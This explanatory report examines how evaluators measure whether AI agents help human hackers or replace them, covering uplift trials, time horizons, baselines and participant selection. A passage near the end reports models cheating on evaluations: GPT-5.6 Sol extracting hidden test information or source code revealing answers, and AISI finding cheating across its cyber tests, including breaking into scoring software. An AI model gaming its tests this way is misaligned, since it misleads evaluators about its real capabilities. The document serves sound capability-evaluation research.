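# Measuring when AI systems cross from assisting attackers to replacing human operators

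## How assistance, autonomy and replacement differ

Offensive cybersecurity is the work of breaking into computer systems. Criminals and states do it, and so do penetration testers, whom organisations pay to find weaknesses before an attacker does. People in all these groups now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes three stages in how this use has changed. In 2023, specialists mostly put questions to a model and did the hacking themselves. In 2024 and 2025, developers connected models to security tools and released many agents, programs in which the model chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next. By 2026, general-purpose models had become good enough at this that Happe, Cito and Wachter ask whether they now beat human penetration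 testers.

An AI system can make a human attacker more effective, or it can carry out the attack itself once someone has set the goal. Researchers study the two with different experiments. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the research organisation RAND set hacking challenges for 157 people and gave half of them AI chatbots, to test whether chatbots help people hack. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off broke into a hardened simulated network without human help. AISI did not measure how much the same models would help a human attacker, as Zorz (2026) points out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

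To find out whether an AI system has replaced the human operator, researchers have to compare people using the AI with the same AI working alone, and most experiments leave that comparison out. Small gains for people using chatbots don't show that the models are incapable of most attacks. Nor can researchers conclude that human hackers are redundant because an agent took over a network.

### Three success rates

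Take one task with a clear finish, and one group of people. Three success rates describe the situation:

- **H**, how often the people succeed without AI.
- **HA**, how often they succeed with it.
- **A**, how often the AI succeeds alone, when a person supplies only the goal and the starting conditions.

*Uplift* is HA − H, the rise in people's performance that the AI causes. *Autonomous performance* is A. *Residual human contribution* is HA − A, the amount people add to what the AI achieves alone. *Replacement* is the point at which that contribution becomes too small to matter for a stated task, group of people and budget.

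Researchers have an established type of experiment for measuring uplift, the human uplift study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define it in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* as a study that measures how access to an AI system affects people's performance relative to a control group, usually with random assignment. They call the name a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

A small residual counts as replacement only if the AI succeeds often enough to be useful. If neither people nor the AI can complete a task, alone or together, then H, HA and A are all zero and so is the residual, but the AI has not replaced anyone.

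One line of algebra ties the quantities together:

HA − H = (A − H) + (HA − A)

Uplift equals how much better the AI performs alone than unaided people do, plus whatever people add to the AI's performance. The same uplift figure can therefore result from people and AI working well together or from an AI so strong that anyone using it does well.

A person's residual contribution can also be negative. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a person can worsen a stronger AI's work by rejecting a correct recommendation because they don't understand it, intervening in something the AI already does better, or becoming less vigilant after a long run of accurate outputs.

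Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores), but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The same team's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) found this pattern for mostly older AI systems. It calls a gain over people alone "augmentation" and a gain over the better of the two "synergy".

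Synergy equals HA minus the larger of H and A, so it matches residual human contribution when the AI is the stronger party and uplift when the person is. A negative average might therefore come from people worsening the results of a stronger AI, or the reverse. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that in the 2024 data, human involvement often reduced performance where the AI was already superior, which is a negative residual. The experiments come from many fields, so they don't measure how often this happens in hacking.

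In the same analysis, only 171 of the 1,955 effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so nobody can calculate a residual for the rest.

### An invented example

The figures below are made up. They follow one hacking task through two generations of AI model.

| | People alone (H) | People with AI (HA) | AI alone (A) | Uplift (HA − H) | Residual (HA − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
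| Novices, early model | 10% | 28% | 5% | 18 points | 23 points |
| Novices, later model | 10% | 90% | 88% | 80 points | 2 points |
| Experts, later model | 60% | 97% | 88% | 37 points | 9 points |

The early model provides assistance in the ordinary sense of the word. Novices who use it succeed 28% of the time, almost three times as often as novices who don't, but the model succeeds only 5% of the time on its own.

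With the later model, uplift more than quadruples to 80 points. Of those, 78 are the AI's lead over unaided novices, and the novices add only 2 points to what the AI achieves alone. Uplift is therefore largest here when the person contributes almost nothing. Researchers who measured H and HA but not A couldn't distinguish this from the AI becoming a far better assistant.

The AI alone succeeds 88% of the time, and experts raise that to 97%. This cuts the failure rate by three quarters, from 12% to 3%. A gang that attacks thousands of weakly protected targets could accept the higher failure rate, but an attacker with one chance at one target probably couldn't. Replacement therefore comes earlier for novices than for experts, and how much earlier depends on how much a failure matters to the attacker.

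A high success rate for the AI alone limits how large the residual can be. With the AI alone at 88%, the residual could not exceed 12 points, however skilled the people were. As agents approach 100% on a test, the residual has to shrink, whether or not experts would still matter on a harder one. This already applies to the newest AISI result, because the two models succeeded in every completed run. A person could have made the attack on that network faster or cheaper but could hardly have raised the success rate.

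Sampling noise can also mislead evaluators. With 50 novices and 50 runs of the agent, the margin of error on the gap between 90% and 88% is about 12 points either way. Samples this small can't distinguish a true residual of 2 points from one of 10 points or from a negative one.

### The tests, and the software around the model

Researchers measure these rates on a few standard kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, a security exercise in which a player recovers a hidden piece of text, the "flag", from a deliberately vulnerable system. CTFs are easy to score because the submitted text is either right or wrong.

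Many CTF challenges isolate a single problem, but a real intrusion usually takes several steps. An *attack chain* is a sequence of steps that must all succeed for the attack to reach its goal. A little human help can greatly raise the success rate of a chain. Suppose an agent faces ten independent steps and succeeds 99% of the time on each of nine, but only 50% of the time on the tenth. It completes the chain in about 46% of attempts. If a person helps only with the weak step and raises its success rate to 99%, the pair complete about 90%. The residual is then about 45 points, though the person may have worked for only a few minutes. The residual therefore measures how much the person's help raises the success rate, but is a very poor measure of how much work they did.

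A *cyber range* is a simulated network on which someone can safely attempt a whole attack. AISI describes its ranges as expert-built networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities, laid out in attack chains that begin at the point of first access. Some evaluators also test for *zero-days*, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Someone hunting for a zero-day has no guarantee that one exists, unlike in a CTF challenge, where the author has planted a flaw to find.

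A language model by itself only produces text. The *scaffold* is the software around it that lets it run tools, keep notes and act over many steps. The *token budget* is the maximum amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. It limits how much work the model can do and how much the attempt costs.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) examines both AI assistance and autonomous agents at a 24-hour university contest with 17 newly written CTF challenges. Forty-one of the 95 contestants joined the study and received an AI assistant built on Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers also ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges with the same models. The best agent solved 12 of the 17 for under $100 and would have come second overall. Many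 contestants had pasted in the whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it, and the researchers concluded that poor prompts and missing context often held teams back more than the model's reasoning did.

That looks like a negative residual for most of the teams. But the contestants worked through a chat assistant and often carried commands and results back and forth by hand, whereas the agents could act directly, so some of the gap comes from the scaffold. It may be a large part, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 challenges with the best of the four scaffolds and 3 with the worst.

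The next comparison held the scaffold fixed. The developers of the best agent returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional guidance. It solved two of them, raising its total from 12 to 14 out of 17. The residual was positive this time, at about 12 percentage points, but I would not rely on it too heavily.

The helpers knew the agent very well, and nobody tested how many of the five it would have solved on a fresh attempt without help. In one intervention, they gave the agent a file that a firewall had blocked, which took little expertise.

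### Why there is no single crossing date

The three success rates can't be used to predict the year AI will replace human hackers, because each rate changes with the test conditions.

How much an AI can do alone depends most obviously on the task. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular reports one model's results on several sets of tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once. On scenarios that require a full attack from end to end, its average success rate was 59%. On challenges that involve finding zero-days in real software and hardware, it solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the "Elite" class. Counting a single success in several tries raises the figure for isolated challenges, but not by enough to explain such a wide spread. On tasks where the AI alone scores zero, any success people have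 with it is, by definition, residual human contribution.

Oddly, the model did better on hard targets than on medium ones. Tang and colleagues saw something similar at their contest, where human teams and agents did not always find the same challenges hard. Agents did better than people at cryptography and worse at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). An agent may have replaced the novice on one kind of problem and still need help with another that people find easier.

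The token budget affects the result just as much. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human expert working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. At an 80% success rate, the best models completed tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and about 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator who tests only at the smaller budget will measure a low A, and may attribute work to people that the model would have done with more compute. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that a tenfold larger budget brought gains of up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator.

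The effect of defences is harder to judge because most tests have included so few. The hardened network in the latest AISI test ran automated protection on its machines, but Zorz notes that it had no security team and no human or AI responders. An agent that acts carelessly on an unmonitored network might be caught on a monitored one. A person who knows when to stay hidden could help a great deal there, though the agent might manage this itself. A success rate from an undefended range can't show whether the person is needed. Partly for this reason, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) call for tests with active defenders in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

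Experts still seem to contribute skill, though little of the evidence for this comes from measurement. In May 2026, Axios reported in *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* that people trying out the strongest cyber models then available in real environments still needed considerable expertise to direct them and check their findings. At a hacking competition later that year, 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Because strong teams chose to bring agents, their scores can't separate the people's contribution from the agents'.

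The reason a person is involved also matters. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a survey of penetration testers, found that 46 of the 60 who mainly give the AI a whole goal and let it plan the steps still reported some human intervention. Practitioners considered a person necessary even if the AI could finish the technical work alone, mainly to control risk and verify results. A hired tester must not disrupt the client's business, but a criminal may not care, so some of the human work in a professional test would not raise an attacker's success rate.

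A crossing may not be permanent. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies conflate how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use it after a few more years of practice. If people learn to steer agents better, HA rises while A stays the same, and a residual that had fallen to zero can reappear.

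## Choosing what the AI result is compared with

Measured uplift depends on what people without the AI can use instead. They might have only their own knowledge, or a search engine and ordinary security software, or an older AI model. Two evaluators can test the same AI system on the same task and report very different uplift because they equipped their comparison groups differently.

### One result, three uplift figures

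Suppose 70% of novices complete a hacking task when they have a new AI model. The table compares them with novices who have something else instead. All the figures are invented.

| What the comparison group has | Its success rate | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No tools or reference material | 4% | 66 points |
| Web search and ordinary security tools | 20% | 50 points |
| A freely downloadable AI model | 62% | 8 points |

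The new model looks like a breakthrough when the comparison group is novices with no tools, but like a minor update when those novices have a downloadable model. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the gain over having no tools, while the second measures the gain over a model that novices can already get.

The comparison with unequipped people measures how much of the necessary knowledge and skill the model can supply. That may be useful for studying the model, but it is a poor guide to the threat because real attackers have search engines and hacking tools. Some of those 66 points come from help that the novices could have found on the web.

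People with web search and ordinary security tools represent attackers as they worked before AI. The 50 points are an estimate of AI's total effect on attackers. They don't isolate the effect of the new model, since older models may already have provided most of the gain.

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what attackers can already get, because attackers will use another model if this one is held back. Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to take away, since anyone can download, run and modify them, and their makers cannot recall them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on a long simulated attack. On tasks that both models always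 solved, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 about $15.

This baseline changes quickly. If downloadable models catch up within half a year, the 8 points in the example could fall to zero even if the new model stays the same. An uplift figure measured against a downloadable model therefore needs a date and that model's name.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large total increase. Suppose the novices' success rate rises from 20% to 33%, 46%, 58% and 70% over four releases. No release adds more than 13 points, but together they add 50. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Evaluators can avoid it by also comparing each model with a fixed older baseline, such as web search.

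The choice of baseline doesn't affect the residual human contribution, because H isn't used to calculate it. If the new model working alone succeeds 66% of the time, the novices add 4 points whether the reported uplift is 66 points or 8. A small uplift over a downloadable model could therefore reassure a developer about a release even though the new model already succeeds nearly as often alone as it does with novices.

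### An internet-only control group

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States that used the web-search baseline. A hacking trial could use the same design. The researchers recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and randomly assigned five to use only the internet and five to use the internet plus ChatGPT o1. Everyone attempted the same harmless three-day biology procedure. One person in the internet-only group and three in the ChatGPT group completed it on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four.

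Uplift was therefore 40 points on one attempt and 20 points on two. Both figures are weak evidence because each group had only five people. Even if ChatGPT had made no difference, random assignment would have produced a first-attempt gap of at least 40 points, in either direction, about half the time.

A specialist also offered guidance to people in either group who got stuck, so the control group had the internet plus occasional expert help. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to complete without AI. When 60% of the control group succeeds, uplift cannot exceed 40 percentage points. They recommend using tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish, or adding constraints such as a time limit.

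That advice makes uplift easier to detect, but it also pushes H towards zero, which leaves the most room for a large result. An evaluator who sets a time limit no real attacker faces could measure a large effect that has little relevance to the threat. Romero-Severson and colleagues partly guard against this by asking that the task also represent something an attacker would do.

### What goes wrong in uplift trials

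Larger trials have problems that more participants won't solve. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about 16 uplift studies, some of them unpublished. The studies had a median of 110 participants, and seven were at least partly about worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers run their own trials.

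Several practitioners worried about control groups using AI anyway. A patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but someone in an internet-only group can open a chatbot in another tab. Such use makes the measured uplift smaller. Suppose the success rates are 20% without AI and 70% with it. If three in ten members of the control group secretly use AI and do as well as the AI group, the control group's success rate rises to 35% and the measured uplift falls from 50 percentage points to 35.

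The interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, and offering an amnesty after the study so that people can admit to cheating. Paying participants for good results can motivate them to try as hard as a real attacker would, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

The AI can also change during a study. One practitioner preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse many more requests, although its name had not changed. If a developer updates a model halfway through a three-month trial, early and late participants use different systems. When the update affects everyone equally, the comparison between groups may still be sound, but the result describes a changing service instead of one model. The proposed remedy is for developers to guarantee researchers a fixed version for the whole study. A fixed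 version matters even more when measuring replacement, because a team that tests people in spring and runs the agent alone in autumn may be comparing the success rates of two different models.

Uneven skill with AI is harder to fix. One interviewee expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but perhaps much more if they had six months to learn. Researchers can test AI skill at recruitment, train everyone beforehand, or balance the groups by experience. If they do none of these, unskilled users lower HA, which reduces both the uplift and the residual. An evaluator might then mistake participants' inexperience with the agent for evidence that people add nothing to it.

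Participants also know whether they have an AI, so their expectations can affect how they work. Researchers can still hide the group assignment from the people who score the results.

Researchers also need to define "without AI" carefully. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocompletion before AI coding assistants, so studies of those assistants measure the gain over autocompletion. Practitioners wanted every study to state which technology the AI replaces, and the field to agree on standard control groups for common settings. They also complained that developers' published summaries often leave out basics such as whether participants had a day or a week.

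Paskov and colleagues collected these remedies but did not test them. Most would make H and HA more reliable but would not provide A. One practitioner came close by proposing to run AI agents through a trial beforehand to find flaws in its design. If researchers also ran an agent on the final tasks, with the same model and a stated budget, they would have all three success rates.

### Expert time as a measure of difficulty

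Evaluators often use expert working time as a baseline when measuring how hard a task an autonomous agent can complete alone. They rate each task's difficulty by how long it takes an expert, then find the difficulty at which the agent starts to fail. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure, called the time horizon, in March 2025.

The evaluator first has to estimate how long an expert needs for each task. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which gives less weight to unusually slow attempts. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses estimates.

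Choosing a different human comparison produces a different scale. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took 40 challenges from professional-level hacking competitions and recorded how long the first human team needed to solve each one. Without guidance, agents at the time could not solve any challenge that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, and the hardest challenge had taken almost 25 hours. The first team to finish is the fastest in the field, so its time will usually be shorter than a typical expert team's, and an 11-minute horizon on Cybench is therefore not equivalent to an 11-minute horizon on METR's scale.

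Next, the evaluator runs the agent on every task, several times each, and records how often it succeeds. An invented agent might produce these results:

| Time an expert needs | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The evaluator then fits a curve that predicts the success rate from the length of the task. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. With task length on a logarithmic scale, it can be written as

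p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the success rate, t is the time an expert needs, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The invented results fit a curve with h = 4 hours and k = 1.

The last step is to read off the task length at a chosen success rate. This agent's 50% time horizon is 4 hours and its 80% time horizon is 1 hour, so a time horizon quoted without its success rate is ambiguous.

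At 99%, the same curve gives a horizon of about two and a half minutes. That number is unreliable because it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. In a January post on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty tasks.

The 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. If an agent improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter and its 80% horizon can fall. The choice of success rate can also change which model looks better. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, lists a longer 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 than for Gemini 3.1 Pro (about 12 hours against 6.4) but a shorter 80% horizon (70 minutes against 90). The margins of error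 overlap so much that either model could be ahead on both.

### How fast the horizon has grown in hacking

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applied this method to offensive cybersecurity. AISI used its narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering. It had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It set the success rate at 80% and limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

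AISI was mainly interested in the trend. In November 2025 it had estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, which means growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, a factor of almost 6 a year. Two models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

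The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. Results from other groups give similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study of hacking by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus estimated a time horizon of about 3 hours for the best models it tested, but it used a 50% success rate, so the figure isn't comparable with AISI's horizons.

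The human timings are a weaker part of the evidence. An error that grows with task length could distort the trend, because newer models' horizons depend on longer tasks. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for those six. If experts overestimated the longest tasks more than the short ones, some of the apparent acceleration could come from their estimates. If every task took experts half as long as AISI thought, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same.

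### Why the measure stopped working near 100%

To find the task length at which an agent's success rate drops to 80%, an evaluator needs tasks that the agent fails, and AISI was running out of them. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

The longest task in the collection would take an expert 12 hours. An agent that never fails might have an 80% horizon of 20 hours or 200, and the results would look the same. Increasing h in the formula always improves the fit to a perfect record, so h has no best value. AISI found that without the cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate horizons.

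The cap makes the calculation possible by causing failures, but it also affects the result. AISI's later study of computing budgets, from mid-2026, found that agents use more tokens on tasks that take people longer. A fixed cap therefore tends to stop the longest tasks first, and some of the failures that determine the horizon are cases where the agent ran out of tokens. For models released over the previous year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If growth is exponential, that shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

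AISI estimated a 14-hour horizon with the larger budget. That is longer than the longest task it had reported in May, so the estimate is probably extrapolated beyond the lengths of the tasks. By late October 2026, AISI had not published a newer doubling-time estimate.

METR has had the same difficulty with its own tasks. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

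Agents can also cheat, and longer tasks won't prevent this. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes extracted hidden test information or source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Statistical choices matter much less. In March, METR (2026) found that capping task length at 8 hours lowered the 50% horizon by only 10–15%.

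AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Cheating is particularly awkward to score in hacking, because finding an unintended way in is part of the skill. An agent that breaks into the scoring software has shown some ability to attack computers, but not the ability the task was supposed to measure.

Some alternatives still work when agents succeed at nearly everything. METR (2026) reviewed ways of comparing people and agents by what they achieve at different levels of spending. One is to fix a success rate and divide what it costs people to reach it by what it costs the agent. This ratio remains meaningful even if the agent beats people at every budget. Another is to find the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats people with the same budget. This suits the common pattern in which agents do better on small budgets and people on large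 ones, but it has no finite value if agents win at every budget.

METR also describes measuring reliability in "nines", where 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. A person who raises an agent's success rate from 99% to 99.9% adds one nine, although the rate rises by less than one percentage point. Measuring that difference would take a lot of testing, because even in 1,000 attempts the agent alone would fail only about 10 times, and the agent and person together about once.

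### From expert hours to replacing an expert

A time horizon of 8 hours, meaning that an AI system completes tasks that take an expert 8 hours, is not enough by itself to conclude that the system can replace an expert for 8 hours. Some of the reasons matter less in hacking than in other work.

A horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish an 8-hour task in a few hours. An agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours fails about half the time on tasks of that length.

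The horizon also doesn't measure how well the agent would handle a full day's work. An expert might spend the day on eight separate one-hour tasks. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each one and its failures are independent, it completes all eight 17% of the time. In many jobs, somebody would have to check which results were wrong. An attacker may not need to, because an attempt to gain access often either works or clearly fails, and the agent can try again.

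METR looked at a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks close to that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only on the tasks with mixed results. The agent could therefore replace an expert on some tasks and fail every time on others that take the expert just as long.

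The human experts in METR's comparison also work at a disadvantage because they come to each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who knows the system would often be faster. An outsider is probably a fair comparison for a criminal breaking into an unfamiliar company. But the same time horizon would overstate how much of the work an agent can replace for a state team that has studied one target for months.

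A horizon measured on one kind of task may not apply to another. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by sight than on software tasks. Results also differ among hacking skills. Irregular reported that, on isolated challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success in network attack simulation and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 52% in evasion, barely above the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If an attack requires staying undetected, a long horizon on other skills doesn't make the human operator unnecessary.

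Ignoring human failures can make an AI agent seem further from replacing experts than it is. Experts don't complete every long task, and METR leaves most failed attempts out of its time estimates because people often fail for unrelated reasons. If experts succeed on only 55% of the 8-hour tasks they attempt, an agent that succeeds on 50% would be close to replacing them.

The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a version of the horizon based on the task length at which the model's success curve crosses that of METR's human testers. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with those testers, which is why the number in the title is so absurdly large. But the testers may not have had strong incentives to succeed. If properly motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same model's horizon would be 36 minutes. A change this large suggests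 that the human data are too weak to show where, or whether, the model overtakes experts.

The most serious gap is that a time horizon does not measure people working with the AI. It combines A, the agent's success rate when working alone, with the time experts need without the agent. METR cautions that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably need more help each time.

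The invented agent from earlier has a 4-hour time horizon and completes 20% of 16-hour tasks. If twenty minutes of expert guidance raises that to 70%, the residual human contribution on those tasks is 50 percentage points. If the guidance makes no difference, the residual is zero, but the agent's time horizon is 4 hours in both cases.

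## Choosing novices, technical users or experts as participants

To measure what people add to an AI agent, evaluators must have people use it, and the result depends on whom they recruit. Evaluators usually sort participants into *skill tiers* by prior security skill. Novices have little or no security training. Technical users can program or manage computers, and may have taken a security course, but have little experience of breaking into systems. Experts break into systems for a living or have comparable experience. Researchers draw the boundaries differently, so a novice in one study might count as a technical user in another.

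### What each group can show

Tests on novices can show whether AI is enlarging the pool of capable attackers. Even a small rise in novices' success rate can matter because there are so many of them. If a million unskilled people attempted an attack and AI raised their success rate from 0.1% to 1%, there would be 9,000 more successful attackers. Raising the success rate of 10,000 experts from 60% to 90% would add only 3,000, though each of them could probably do more damage. Tests on novices can't show whether human skill still matters, because novices have little of it.

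Technical users are the closest match to mid-level criminals, who can run other people's attack tools but struggle when the tools fail. Testing them with AI can show whether it raises such people to expert level. The experiment also needs experts working on the same tasks without AI, as a standard for the technical users to reach.

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Decompiling the Synergy*, in which 24 novices and 24 experts reverse engineered two programs. Using a language model doubled the novices' rate of understanding (points scored per unit of time) and brought them level with the experts, who gained almost nothing from it.

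Experts can show whether AI makes skilled attackers faster or lets them reach new targets. If they already succeed at every task without AI, the evaluator has to time them or find harder tasks. Only experts can show whether the best human operators still improve on the agent's results. If experts with an agent do no better than the agent alone on tasks it often fails, less skilled people probably won't either. But if novices don't improve the agent's results, experts still might, and by a lot.

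A follow-up on the same two programs, *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), compared nine AI models, working without human help, with the top-ranked people from the earlier experiment. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched these people on both programs, meaning the researchers could rule out a shortfall of more than one point on a seven-point scale. That margin is fairly generous, and nobody tested the same experts working with those three models.

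### Screening for security knowledge and AI skill

Participants differ in how much they know about security and in how well they use AI. A student who knows no security may have far more practice with AI agents than an experienced penetration tester. If the experts in a study are worse at using AI than the novices, the evaluator may conclude that AI helps experts less, when they only needed more practice with it. AI skill can make a large difference. At the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, it partly made up for a lack of security knowledge.

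The easiest way to screen participants is to ask them about their skills. Tang and colleagues asked contestants how well they knew each subject and how many security challenges they had solved with AI. The number of past contests would have been a misleading measure of skill, since eight of the ten highest scorers had attended two or fewer. But people misjudge their own ability, and a paid study gives them a reason to exaggerate it.

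GAMBiT, a US research project that studies how attackers behave, compared two stricter screening methods. It cut 269 candidates to 61 and watched those 61 work on a cyber range for two days. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) reports that people with the OSCP, a professional hacking certificate, got further than people without it.

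Scores on a purpose-built skills test also predicted progress, but only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.34 (a correlation of 1 would mean that the test ranked everyone in the same order as their progress). The test explained about 5% of the variation in progress beyond what the certificate explained. It may predict progress better than these figures suggest, because the screening had already removed the least able candidates. The study recommends using both methods. A certificate is quick to check, but requiring one excludes capable self-taught people, who presumably include many criminals.

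Evaluators can balance AI skill across groups even if they can't measure it precisely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an uplift study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for which more than 2,000 people registered. The researchers asked about relevant coursework and experience with language models, and checked every registrant by hand. They then tried to give the three experimental groups the same mix of AI experience levels.

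Balancing the groups makes the comparison between them fairer, but if no participant has run an agent before, the study still measures only what beginners can do with one. To test AI skill separately from security knowledge, evaluators could give candidates a short exercise with the agent that doesn't involve hacking.

### Stand-ins for criminals and state operators

Researchers can hardly recruit a representative sample of criminals or state hackers, so they use substitutes. Romero-Severson and colleagues expected most uplift studies to use college students, who are probably motivated and already familiar with AI. *Criminal expertise and hacking efficiency* (2024) analysed how 69 computing students attacked a vulnerable website in a monitored laboratory. IARPA (2025), a US intelligence research agency, describes an experiment that used 34 experienced red teamers, professionals who imitate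 attackers, as a "proxy for hackers".

Expert participants may have an attacker's technical skill and still behave differently. Volunteers lose nothing by giving up, whereas a criminal who expects a large payment has a reason to continue. The red teamers in the IARPA experiment worked alone in two one-hour sessions, while a state group can assign several specialists to one target for months. Professionals are also used to staying within a client's limits.

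These differences between testers and real attackers could lead a study to overestimate or underestimate how much humans still contribute. A team of specialists with months to prepare might add far more to an agent than a lone tester does in an afternoon. But an attacker with that much time can also let the agent try many times, which makes it more likely to succeed without help.

Researchers can at least record how closely their participants resemble the attackers of interest. IARPA (2025) lists team size, campaign length and years of experience among the items in GAMBiT's screening questionnaire. An evaluator could use such answers to check whether people who have worked in teams on long campaigns benefit more from an agent than people who haven't.

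### Meta's 2024 trial

An early uplift trial in hacking shows how much the choice of participants and the trial's design can matter. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B helped the company's employees attack practice machines. Of 141 volunteers, 97 were eligible, 85 had a scheduled session and 62 finished. The researchers classed half of the 62 as experts, based on self-reported experience such as professional hacking work, competitions or certificates.

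The other 31 participants counted as novices, but they had technical backgrounds, and everyone in the trial had to be familiar with the Linux command line. In many other studies they would count as technical users. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people with no technical skill.

Each participant spent an hour attacking one machine with a search engine, then an hour attacking another with a search engine and Llama 3. Both machines were rated "easy". Llama 3 had no content restrictions, but participants could use it only as a chatbot and had to copy text back and forth. The researchers divided the attack into four phases, from finding the target to taking full control, and checked participants' self-reported times against a record of their commands.

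With the AI, novices completed 22% more phases and were about 9 minutes faster per phase, while experts completed 6% fewer phases and were less than 2 minutes faster. Neither difference in completion was statistically significant, and no novice completed every phase on either machine.

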